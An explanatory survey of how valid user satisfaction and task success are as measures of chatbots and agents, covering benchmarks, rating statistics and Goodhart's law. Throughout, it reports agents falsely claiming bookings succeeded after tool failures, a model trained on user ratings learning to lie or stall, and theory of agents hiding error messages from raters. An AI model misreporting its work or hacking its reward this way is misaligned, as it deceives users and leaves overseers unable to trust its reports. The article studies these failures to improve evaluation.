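# How valid are user satisfaction and task success as measures of chatbots and embodied agents?

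## What satisfaction and task success are meant to measure

A chatbot is a program that converses with people. An agent, in current usage, is a chatbot whose language model can also call software tools to do things such as search a database, pay a bill or send an email. An embodied agent acts through a body, such as a robot in a real or virtual kitchen. Developers and researchers compare these systems mostly by user satisfaction and task success. User satisfaction is a person's approval of an interaction, and task success is whether the person's goal was met. Because people tend to like systems that do what they ask, and approval is much easier to collect, evaluators may be tempted to use satisfaction as a substitute for task success.

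Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight from Friday to Saturday. The agent finds a seat, quotes the fare difference, gets the customer's consent and calls the booking tool. The tool fails, but the agent tells the customer that they are now on the Saturday flight. The customer, who can see only the chat, is pleased and sincerely gives five stars. The airline's database still holds the Friday reservation, so the task has failed even though satisfaction is high.

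In a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, an agent clicked the payment button on a flight-booking site, did not inspect the page that followed, and reported a payment confirmation that appears nowhere in the tool's output (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). It then put two "confirmed" flights in a calendar and told the user that the booking was complete. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as failing twice, since the tool fails and then the agent reports a success without evidence.

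Whether an agent reports a tool failure honestly seems to depend heavily on how the tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that could never return the value a user wanted. Under an ordinary deployment prompt, none of the model's answers was dishonest when the tool returned an explicit error, but 45.3% were when it reported "ok" and returned a blanked-out value. Dishonest answers included both unsupported values and false excuses for not giving one. The tests involved look-ups rather than bookings, and most of the work used one model. Still, the results suggest that the booking tool in the example probably failed quietly, returning a normal-looking reply without making a new reservation. If so, even the agent had no clear sign that the booking had failed.

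### The forms the two measures take

Users report their satisfaction through ratings, surveys, thumbs up or down, and pairwise votes, in which they read answers from two systems and pick the better one. Analysts also infer satisfaction from whether users come back, rephrase a request (usually a bad sign) or leave.

The false confirmation does well on nearly all of these measures. It earns five stars and a thumbs-up, and would probably win a pairwise vote against an agent that admitted the tool had failed. The customer closes the chat without rephrasing anything, which looks like a good sign in the logs. Behaviour over a longer period might reveal the failure, because a customer who discovers the Friday reservation at the airport may never use the agent again. By then, though, it is hard to trace the lost customer back to that conversation.

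The user is one of three kinds of judge that can decide whether a task succeeded. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) paid participants to play customers and then judge success by choosing one of five answers. These ranged from two kinds of "no" (company policy stood in the way, or the agent failed) through "partially" to a result beyond expectations. The question is about the outcome rather than how pleasant the chat was, but the customer in the example would still answer yes.

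An observer can also judge, either a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores a transcript or video of a run. An observer who has only the chat knows no more than the customer, but a record that includes the tool calls may reveal the failure. In one run that Baek and colleagues report, an agent's email to a new employee mentioned an attached handbook. The LLM judge, which had the tool calls, marked the item as failed because the email had no attachment. A judge may still overlook evidence that is in the record.

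Finally, a success check is a rule or program that marks a run as passed or failed, for example by comparing the final database with the expected one. It would catch the missing Saturday reservation, but somebody has to write down the right final state beforehand. That is feasible for a few hundred test tasks but much harder for live customers, because nobody has annotated what they want.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

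Many studies of these questions use the same test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 tasks in a fictional shop and 50 at a fictional airline. A language model, called a simulated user, plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that fixes who the customer is and what they want. The agent has tools that read and change a database, and a written policy that, for instance, forbids changing a basic economy ticket. The simulated user receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls. At the end, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and looks for any required information in the agent's messages. A run passes only if both are right. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps both settings and adds a telecom one, where the simulated user also has tools for operating a mock phone, for example to read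 its status bar or switch off airplane mode. In the telecom setting, the program checks conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 published τ²-bench runs and counted how often the agent's closing message claimed success in the failed ones. It did so in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where customers can check the result themselves. Advani classified the messages using keyword patterns, which agreed with a human reader on 91.5% of a sample of 200. Agents may make fewer false claims to customers who can check, but troubleshooting a phone also differs from changing a booking in other ways, and Advani calls for tests in more settings of this kind before anyone treats the link as causal.

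### Success for an agent with a body

For an embodied agent, the goal is usually a physical state. A robot that has to reach the kitchen succeeds if it stops within a set distance of the target, and one that has to put a mug on a shelf succeeds if the mug is there when the trial ends. In a simulator, a program can read the positions directly. With real hardware, a person often watches and marks the trial, or an LLM judge scores a video.

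Someone standing in the room can see the mug, so the mistake in the flight example is less likely here. But they may still miss a hairline crack in the mug, and they will know little about an errand the robot ran two floors down.

The sim-to-real gap is a robotics term for the difference between results in simulation and results in the real world, where a robot that worked in simulation may fail. Zhou and colleagues also use it for the difference between results with simulated users and results with real ones, since simulated users may behave unlike the customers they replace.

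### Reliable measures that are still wrong

The reliability of a measure is how consistently it gives the same result when the same thing is measured again. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, distinguishes stability over time, agreement between versions of a test, and consistency among the items within it. Agreement between raters is another form of reliability. Yao and colleagues use the word for the consistency of the agent, which can be low even when the measure is perfectly reliable. Their pass^k is the chance that an agent solves a task in all of k independent attempts. If it succeeds in c of n trials, they estimate this chance as C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C counts the ways of choosing k trials, and average over tasks. An agent that solves a task in six of eight trials scores 75% for k = 1 and about 54% for k = 2.

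Construct validity is how well a measure captures the quality it is said to capture. In psychology, a construct is an idea, such as satisfaction, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to measure through questions or counts.

If fifty people were shown the flight conversation and all gave it five stars, their ratings would be a highly reliable and probably valid measure of how the conversation comes across. The ratings would be just as reliable but worthless as a measure of whether the flight was changed, because none of the fifty people know whether it was. Asking fifty more would not help. So it makes little sense to call satisfaction ratings valid or invalid without saying what somebody wants to infer from them.

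*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists two ways in which validity breaks down, and both occur in the example. First, something irrelevant may affect the score, such as superficial fluency, length or, in the example, the agent's confident tone. Second, the measure may cover only part of the construct, which can happen with success checks. Yao and colleagues concede that a run can pass their check even if the agent processed a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) adds that a measure that is valid in one context may not be valid in another. For example, a thumbs up is decent evidence that a joke succeeded, since a joke is mostly meant to get a reaction from the user, but it is poor evidence that a booking did.

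A biased score can sometimes be enough for a buyer who only wants to choose between two agents. Suppose agents A and B actually succeed in 60% and 50% of tasks, and a lenient judge scores them at 90% and 80%. Both scores are far too high, but their order is right. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) call this ranking validity and distinguish it from construct validity. Ranking validity holds only while the inflation is roughly equal for every system. If B starts to confirm bookings that never went through and A does not, customers may rate B higher.

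The same paper defines the satisfaction–success gap as the percentage of interactions rated satisfactory in which the task failed. For its human raters, the gap was 57.5%. Interpreting this figure also requires the failure rate over all interactions. If an airline's agent fails in a fifth of all interactions and in a fifth of those rated satisfactory, the airline learns nothing about whether a task succeeded from knowing that the customer was satisfied.

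### How researchers have used the words

Researchers do not agree on what they are measuring. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, reviewed 122 studies of systems that help users complete tasks, mostly in text, and counted 109 distinct constructs. Satisfaction was the most common, followed by correctness, and each occurred at least 20 times. Quality and efficiency each occurred 16 times, and success, as a separate construct, occurred fewer than 15 times.

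The definitions vary a good deal:

| Construct | What studies took it to mean | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Expectations met; or getting the wanted information, in comfort and in acceptable time | Almost always a survey, with anything from a single question to a ten-item usability scale |
| Correctness | True information; or the right guess at what the user wants; sometimes mixed with relevance | Accuracy scores, conversation logs compared with records, or a single question to users |
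| Quality | Factual accuracy, fluency, lack of repetition, or several of these together | Surveys, interviews, response times, word overlap with a reference answer |
| Efficiency | Reaching the goal at low cost, usually in time | Number of turns, minutes, or the user's impression of speed |

Surveys and ratings were used in 81 of the papers to measure 91 different constructs. BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the words a text shares with a reference text, was used to measure more than five. Every study that asked people about correctness used a single question. According to Braggaar and colleagues, few authors defined their constructs, and hardly any offered evidence that their measures were valid.

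So two papers that both report a satisfaction of 4 out of 5 may have measured very different things. Some of these definitions also count reaching one's goal as part of being satisfied. A study whose questionnaire follows such a definition will find some relation between satisfaction and success because the questionnaire asks about both. It asks about success as the user perceived it, so the customer in the flight example would report that the goal was reached.

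The review's search ended in December 2021, before chatbots built on large language models became common, and it left out most work on spoken and open-ended conversation. The review predicts that the same constructs will stay in use, and that correctness will become more important now that fluent text is easy to produce.

### When the score becomes the goal

If the airline trains its agent on customers' thumbs ratings, and customers rate false confirmations higher than honest reports of failure, the agent will give false confirmations more often. Its score will rise while customers keep missing their flights. Raising a score in ways that don't serve the goal it stands for is called metric gaming. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score is a training reward or the agent's stated target. Neither term implies that the agent intends to cheat.

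Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced the effect in almost exactly this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to disapprove when the model told them about the error, and during training it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, or kept asking for details as though it had never tried to book.

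An airline that tries out ten agents and keeps the one with the best ratings may end up with the one that claims success most readily, even if it doesn't train any of them. Success checks can also fail, since an agent with enough access could alter the record being checked without issuing a ticket.

The usual safeguard is a held-out measure, a second measure of the same goal that the system was neither trained on nor shown. The airline might pick a hundred conversations at random each week and have someone look up the reservations. If the thumbs ratings improve but the reservations don't, the improvement is suspect. A follow-up survey on the evening of the chat would technically be held out too, but it would be of little use because the customers would still believe they are flying on Saturday.

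## Theory: random error, biased samples and the effect of selecting on a score

Satisfaction and success scores can be wrong even if no agent gives a false confirmation and nobody trains on the score. Small samples, inconsistent ratings and unrepresentative raters distort them, and so does keeping whichever system scores best. A few calculations with invented figures illustrate how large these effects can be.

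### Small samples

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 20 trials. Its success rate is 50%, but another 20 trials would probably give a different figure. If the trials are independent, the standard error of a success rate p over n trials is √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it is about 50% ± 22 points. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 30% or as high as 70%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many trials.

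This formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an agent passes all 10 of its trials, the interval has zero width, as if the agent could never fail. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot control policies automatically, instead uses the Wilson interval, which works better at these extremes. For the same 10 successes, it runs from 72% to 100%.

Comparing two systems is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. With 20 trials each and rates near 50%, the interval for the difference is about ±31 points. If agents A and B truly succeed in 60% and 50% of tasks, B will still score higher than A in about one such test in five. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per system. That number gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of finding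 one where none exists.

A test may also contain fewer independent trials than it seems. Suppose the 20 trials are five repeats of four tasks, and the agent either always passes a task or always fails it. As evidence about tasks in general, the test is then worth only four trials, and the interval grows to about ±49 points. Only new tasks would narrow it, not more repeats. The intervals in *MESA* (2026), a robotics benchmark, cover variation between runs of a single trained copy of each model, but not variation from retraining the model or choosing other tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argued for intervals in tests of language models at a time when even limited ones like these were often missing.

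### Unreliable ratings

Random error also makes related things look less related. Classical test theory, a standard statistical account of psychological tests, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is then the true score's share of the variance in observed scores. Independent errors widen the spread of two measures without adding anything to what they have in common, so they weaken the correlation between them:

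observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose satisfaction and task success truly correlate at 0.6, and that reliability is 0.5 for the satisfaction ratings and 0.8 for the success judgements. The observed correlation will be 0.6 × √0.4, or about 0.38. A researcher who squares it would conclude that success accounts for 14% of the variation in satisfaction, when the true figure is 36%.

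Averaging several ratings of each conversation increases reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k ratings, each with a reliability of ρ, has a reliability of kρ/(1+(k−1)ρ). Averaging four ratings would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and the observed correlation to 0.48.

So a weak correlation in a noisy study doesn't show that satisfaction and success are only weakly related. But researchers should be careful about correcting it upwards. The "true score" in this theory is only the average that repeated measurement would give, so if a false confirmation fools every rater, their mistake is part of the true score. The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. If the same customer gives the rating and judges whether the task succeeded, a good mood or a false confirmation may raise both answers. If the errors in the example correlated at 0.8, the observed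 correlation would be about 0.63, slightly above the true one.

### Who answers

Ratings from volunteers can also be biased if satisfaction affects who responds. Suppose an airline's agent has a million users and 60% are satisfied with it, but 2% of the satisfied users leave a rating and only 0.5% of the others do. Then 12,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users respond, so observed approval is 12,000/14,000, or about 86%. The sampling error is only about ±0.6 points, but the figure is 26 points too high.

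The bias depends on the ratio of the two response rates. There are 1.5 content users for every discontented one, and content users are four times as likely to respond, so there are six content raters for every discontented one and observed approval is 86%. If discontented users were four times as likely to respond instead, observed approval would be only 27%. If a redesigned rating button made content users twice as likely to respond rather than four times, observed approval would fall from 86% to 75% even though users' satisfaction had not changed.

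A bias that is the same for every agent would still leave them in the right order. A second agent that satisfies 50% of its users, with the same response rates as the first, would show 80% satisfaction among respondents. But if it tires out its dissatisfied users so much that only 0.25% of them respond, it would show 89% and rank above the better agent.

Because only 1.4% of users respond in the original example, the ratings alone are compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from 1.2% to 99.8%. More volunteers would hardly narrow this range. Surveying a small random sample of users and following up with those who don't reply would be more useful.

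### Choosing the system with the best score

Suppose a company tests 100 systems whose true success rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the true rates and the errors are both normally distributed. The standard deviation of the scores is then √(25+25), or about 7.1 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the company can expect a top score of about 78%. Error makes up half of the variance in the scores, so on average it also makes up half of the top score's lead over the mean, and the winner's true success rate will be about 69%.

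The share of the lead that is real equals the reliability of the score, which is one half in this case. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that we should expect the chosen system to do worse than its score even if every estimate is unbiased. The error comes from choosing a system because its score was high. If the company tested three equally good systems with the same measurement error, the top score would be about 4 points too high on average.

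The company got 69% instead of the 78% it hoped for, but this is still better than the 60% a random choice would have given it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with choosing the best option in an experiment, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimated and true value from regret, the gap in true value between the best option and the chosen one. The first gap here is about 9 points. The truly best of the 100 systems would succeed in about 72.5% of tasks, so the regret is less than 4 points. A company that only wants a good system should care about the regret. If it plans to advertise the 78%, it should first retest the winner on fresh trials.

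The result changes if error and quality are correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for normally distributed quality and error with variances a and b and covariance c. Quality accounts for a share (a+c)/(a+b+2c) of a very high score's lead over the average. They state the formula for cases where quality varies more than error, which ensures that the share is positive. If error varies more, selection can do harm. For example, worse agents might claim success more freely and so receive more inflated scores. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25, and the system with the best score is probably worse than average.

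### Rare but very large errors

The effect of selecting on a score also depends on how common extreme errors are. If errors follow a normal distribution, extreme ones are so rare that a very high score usually takes both luck and real quality. Extreme errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, and a very high score is then most likely the result of one very large error.

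*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the average quality of selected systems changes as the score needed for selection rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average approaches that of all systems. If the error has a light tail and quality has no upper limit, the average keeps rising.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) combined a quality between 0 and 1 with a power-law error to form a score. As selection on the score became stricter, average quality first rose and then fell sharply to its starting level. By their rule of thumb, keeping less than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the correlation between score and quality is 0.99.

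Success rates and star ratings have a maximum, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed, but a rare exploit can have much the same effect. Suppose one in 100 candidate agents confirms every booking, whether or not it went through, and so scores 95% when its true success rate is 40%. The other candidates are like those in the previous example.

| Agents tested | Chance that at least one has the exploit | Expected true success rate of the top scorer |
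|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 51% |
| 500 | 99% | 40% |

Testing ten agents leads to a better choice than testing one, but testing 500 almost guarantees a bad choice. Researchers have measured similar rises and falls during training. If the agents with the exploit were of average quality, the last figure would be about 60%, and the search would neither improve nor worsen the choice.

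It's unclear how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are language models that predict how much people would like an answer. The first model's scores for random text looked roughly normal. The second model's scores looked roughly normal for text from a chatbot but were ambiguous for random text. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were small, and the researchers suspect that real errors are not independent of quality.

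A system may also be able to change the error by influencing its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The test used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm underestimated this drift. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction, but the version with the highest test score (61,099) had an actual satisfaction score of only 986, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence because the model is very simple.

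### Goodhart's law

While discussing monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

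The shortfall among the 100 systems is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a noisy score also selects for noise. Any imperfect measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much to lower a high score.

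In extremal Goodhart, selection leads into a range where the old relationship between the score and quality no longer holds. If users prefer 200-word answers to 50-word ones, a developer might conclude that longer answers are better and end up with a chatbot that writes 2,000-word answers. This problem is harder to foresee because the developer has no data on answers that long.

Causal Goodhart occurs when whoever uses the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal. Satisfied users tend to return, but an operator who sends daily reminders may get people to return without making them more satisfied. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with other goals exploits the measure. A vendor whose fee depends on ratings could show the rating form only after chats that went well. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that people in colonial India began breeding cobras when British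 officials paid a reward for dead ones.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the regressional variant doesn't feel like what Goodhart was talking about. The second point seems fair, because random error makes the chosen system less good than it looks, while the other mechanisms can make it worse than the system it replaces.

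### When a proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a proxy, a score that stands in for the real goal, can never worsen performance on that goal. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank at least one pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, in opposite orders. Formally, there are policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average rewards that policy π earns under the two functions.

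In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's order of two cleaning plans, although it may tie plans that the owner ranks differently or rank plans that the owner values equally. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the owner's order.

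But even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns one true point and no proxy points. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns half a point on average on both, so it does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives all policies the same value. The same holds for the set of policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

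An airline choosing among ten finished agents might therefore find a safe proxy. It can't count on finding one when it trains an agent, because training adjusts the model through a more or less continuous range of policies.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also addresses only whether hacking is possible, so a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or training would never come near either policy. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

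*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that may be more useful in practice, and that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls less strict. The definition starts from a base policy, such as the system in use today, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the airline's present agent succeeds in 60% of tasks, and the ratings suggest 80% for a new agent trained on them. By this definition, reward hacking has occurred if the new agent really succeeds in 55% of tasks, but not if it succeeds in 65%, even though the ratings exaggerate its success in both cases.

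### What the rater can see

The customer with the Friday reservation gave a wrong rating because they couldn't see the airline's database. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when developers train a model on the preferences of people who see only part of its work. In their mathematical model, each run has a true value, G. The rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the run by its expected value under that belief, G_obs. Two runs that look identical to the rater have the same G_obs, even if their true values differ. With unlimited feedback, standard training favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which is the one that looks best to the rater.

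Suppose a changed reservation is worth 1 to customers and an unchanged one 0, and customers think that 95% of confirmations are true. They would then rate both true and false confirmations 0.95, and an honest report of failure 0. If changing the reservation requires an extra question that annoys customers and lowers their rating by 0.05, the agent gets 0.90 for making the change. It would get better ratings by confirming changes without trying to make them.

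Making raters more suspicious doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. If raters think it unlikely that an empty log conceals a failure, the agent learns to hide the errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because raters overestimate the result by more than they would with the best policy. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message, and raters who are too suspicious of an empty log lead the agent to print long, unwanted reports. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

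Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy with the best ratings is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not get the best ratings, the best-rated policy must show at least one of these two failures compared with the optimal one. The proof assumes that the state of the world fully determines what the rater sees, and that raters choose according to expected value, with some randomness. The best-rated policy may also be the best, so the proof doesn't show that ratings always mislead. The model also leaves out agents that directly tell raters how the work went, as the airline's agent does, and the paper mentions this as an additional problem.

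If developers know exactly what raters see and believe, they can correct for some of this. In four small simulated cases where standard training failed, this correction produced the optimal policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding its errors. Raters would have given exactly the same feedback under several different reward functions, including some that favour hiding errors, so developers could not have told these functions apart even with unlimited ratings.

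## Studies that compare satisfaction with success

If Lang and colleagues' model is right, satisfaction ratings should track task success only to the extent that raters can tell whether the system succeeded. Studies that measured both in the same conversations allow a rough check. Researchers in the 1990s found that people were more satisfied with systems that had completed the task, but a 2026 study of customer-service agents found no such link.

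### PARADISE

One of two Italian train-timetable agents completed more enquiries than the other, but its calls were about twice as long, and it was unclear which difference mattered more. In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed settling such questions by finding which features of a call best predict users' satisfaction.

They describe a task as a table of attributes and values, together with a key that lists the correct values for each test scenario:

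| Attribute | Possible values | Key for one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Torino |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Milano |
| Part of the day | Morning, evening | Evening |
| Departure time | 6am, 8am, 6pm, 8pm | 8pm |

After the call, the evaluator compares the values that the caller and the agent ended up with to the key. If the agent mishears a city and the caller corrects it, the task still succeeds, but the extra exchange counts as a cost. Success is then

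κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of values that match the key and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. A κ of 0 means that the agent did no better than chance, and 1 means that it got everything right. To estimate P(E), Walker and colleagues square each value's share of all the entries in the keys and add up the squares.

Walker and colleagues give a hypothetical example, based loosely on the Italian comparison, in which two agents each handle 100 calls with four attributes per call, or 400 values. Agent A gets 318 right, so P(A) is 0.795. P(E) is 0.079, so κ is (0.795 − 0.079)/(1 − 0.079), or 0.777. Agent B gets 236 right and has a κ of 0.555.

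Pooling the attributes in this way inflates κ, as they note. Someone guessing between morning and evening will be right half the time, but the pooled calculation treats "evening" as one of 14 values that the agent might have picked. Calculating κ for each attribute and averaging the results gives about 0.70 for Agent A and 0.41 for Agent B. Agent A still scores higher, but Agent B looks much worse than it does in the pooled calculation.

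The second formula combines success with costs:

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances. N converts a figure into standard deviations from the mean, so that the weights are comparable. To find the weights α and wᵢ, the evaluator asks users how satisfied they were and fits a linear regression that predicts their answers from success and costs. For 16 imaginary users, this gives 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs), where repairs are utterances that sort out misunderstandings. The formula accounts for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. Agent A is more successful with these users than agent B (an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66) but needs far more repairs. B therefore gets the better performance score, although the difference is not quite statistically significant.

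Under PARADISE, an agent can score higher than another while completing fewer tasks, if its users are more satisfied. This is reasonable when users know whether their tasks were completed. When they don't, the method can't reveal the problem, because it treats satisfaction as the standard. If customers were equally pleased with real and false confirmations, the regression would give success little or no weight, and the evaluator might conclude that success is unimportant. The regression is still useful for studying satisfaction, because the weight on success shows how closely satisfaction follows success when the other predictors are held constant.

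### TOOT

TOOT was a telephone system that looked up American train times. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan had 20 AT&T summer employees, all new to such systems, carry out four tasks each. Only half could change, during the call, how TOOT asked questions and confirmed answers.

After each call, users answered eight questions, which gave a satisfaction score from 8 to 40. They also wrote down the departure time and travel time they had been given. Each task had only one correct train, so Litman and Pan could judge success from what users wrote down rather than from their opinion of whether they had succeeded.

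The best-fitting formula was

Satisfaction = 0.45·N(speech recognition) + 0.33·N(success) − 0.14·N(time)

which accounted for 55% of the variance in satisfaction. That figure covers all three predictors, so it overstates the contribution of success alone. The comparison between the two groups points the same way. Users who could adapt TOOT succeeded in 80% of tasks, against 55% for the others, and their average satisfaction was 31.6 against 26.7.

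Callers could notice many of TOOT's mistakes as they happened. In one call, a user wanted a train to Chicago on Saturday at 8am, and TOOT offered to look for one to DC on Tuesday at 11:45. A caller who has several such exchanges will be annoyed and is also more likely to end up without the right train. Some of the link between satisfaction and success may also come from the questionnaire, which asked whether it was easy to find the wanted schedule and whether the system understood what the user said. The 80 calls came from only 20 people, so they weren't independent.

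Usability tests of ordinary software have produced similar results. *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) analysed 90 such tests and found correlations of about 0.44 to 0.51 between people's satisfaction with a task and measures of their performance on it. One measure therefore accounted for at most about a quarter of the variance in the other, so satisfaction in these tests was a real but weak indicator of success.

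### Applying PARADISE to a coding assistant

An evaluator who has the PARADISE weights can in principle predict satisfaction without more surveys. Walker and colleagues advised caution about using the weights for other agents or tasks. Litman and Pan's results were consistent with earlier AT&T studies, in which success and dialogue quality were also the most important predictors of satisfaction, but all of these studies tested telephone systems from one laboratory.

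In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (2026), Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues applied the method to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant based on a language model. Programmers used it to judge whether the code of a health-records system met requirements drawn from HIPAA, an American privacy regulation. The assistant had to rate how well the code met each requirement on a four-level scale, explain the rating, and point to the relevant code. Two experts had agreed on reference answers beforehand.

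Participants rated all three parts of the assistant's answers about 3.3 out of 4 on average, where 3 meant "agree". Compared with the experts' answers, the assistant's F1 score was 0.381 for its judgements of the level and 0.203 for its code locations. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of given answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that are found). For one requirement about *creating* passwords, the assistant cited a file for *resetting* them, and the participant strongly agreed with its answer.

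The exact size of this seemingly large gap means little, because F1 and a four-point rating are different scales, and choosing a neighbouring level on the experts' scale counts as a complete miss. The figures for code location may also contain an error, because the F1 score is higher than both the precision (0.151) and the recall (0.142), which can't happen if all three cover the same answers.

For the regression, Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues started with 21 possible predictors and removed them one at a time until only significant ones were left:

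Satisfaction = −0.583·N(words per response) − 0.485·N(turns that gave data) + 0.422·N(proactive turns)

The number of turns that gave data correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so the second term is practically a penalty for long conversations. Task success was the last predictor removed, with a p-value of 0.134. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that whether the system was right did not predict satisfaction. This conclusion is too strong, because the regression used only 32 dialogues. If success and satisfaction had a true correlation of 0.3, a simple test with 32 dialogues would detect it less than 40% of the time, and starting with 21 predictors makes the result even less reliable.

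But the formula differs from TOOT's. Speech recognition doesn't apply to typed chat, and the length of individual responses, which wasn't among TOOT's predictors, has the largest weight. A developer who applied TOOT's weights to Copilot would have no good reason to trust the predictions. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also warn developers against training an assistant on the Copilot formula, since this might make its wrong answers more convincing instead of making it more accurate.

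### GAUGE

Many developers choose between customer-service agents by having simulated customers talk to each one and an LLM judge score the transcripts. Bodhwani and colleagues designed GAUGE to test whether this method picks the agents that succeed at their tasks. They ran 25 agents on τ²-bench's shop and airline tasks and collected about 3,700 transcripts. The agents were 13 models from six companies, nearly all run at two levels of output randomness. They counted a task as a success if it passed τ²-bench's check.

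They also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations, four of them deliberately impaired. Three people rated 150 transcripts on a seven-point scale without knowing the configuration or whether the task had succeeded. These transcripts apparently all came from the Sonnet configurations, so the human ratings cover only versions of one model, not the 25 agents.

The satisfaction–success gap of 57.5% comes from this panel. The published totals are enough to work out the rest of the comparison:

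| Panel's rating | Task failed | Task succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All transcripts | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

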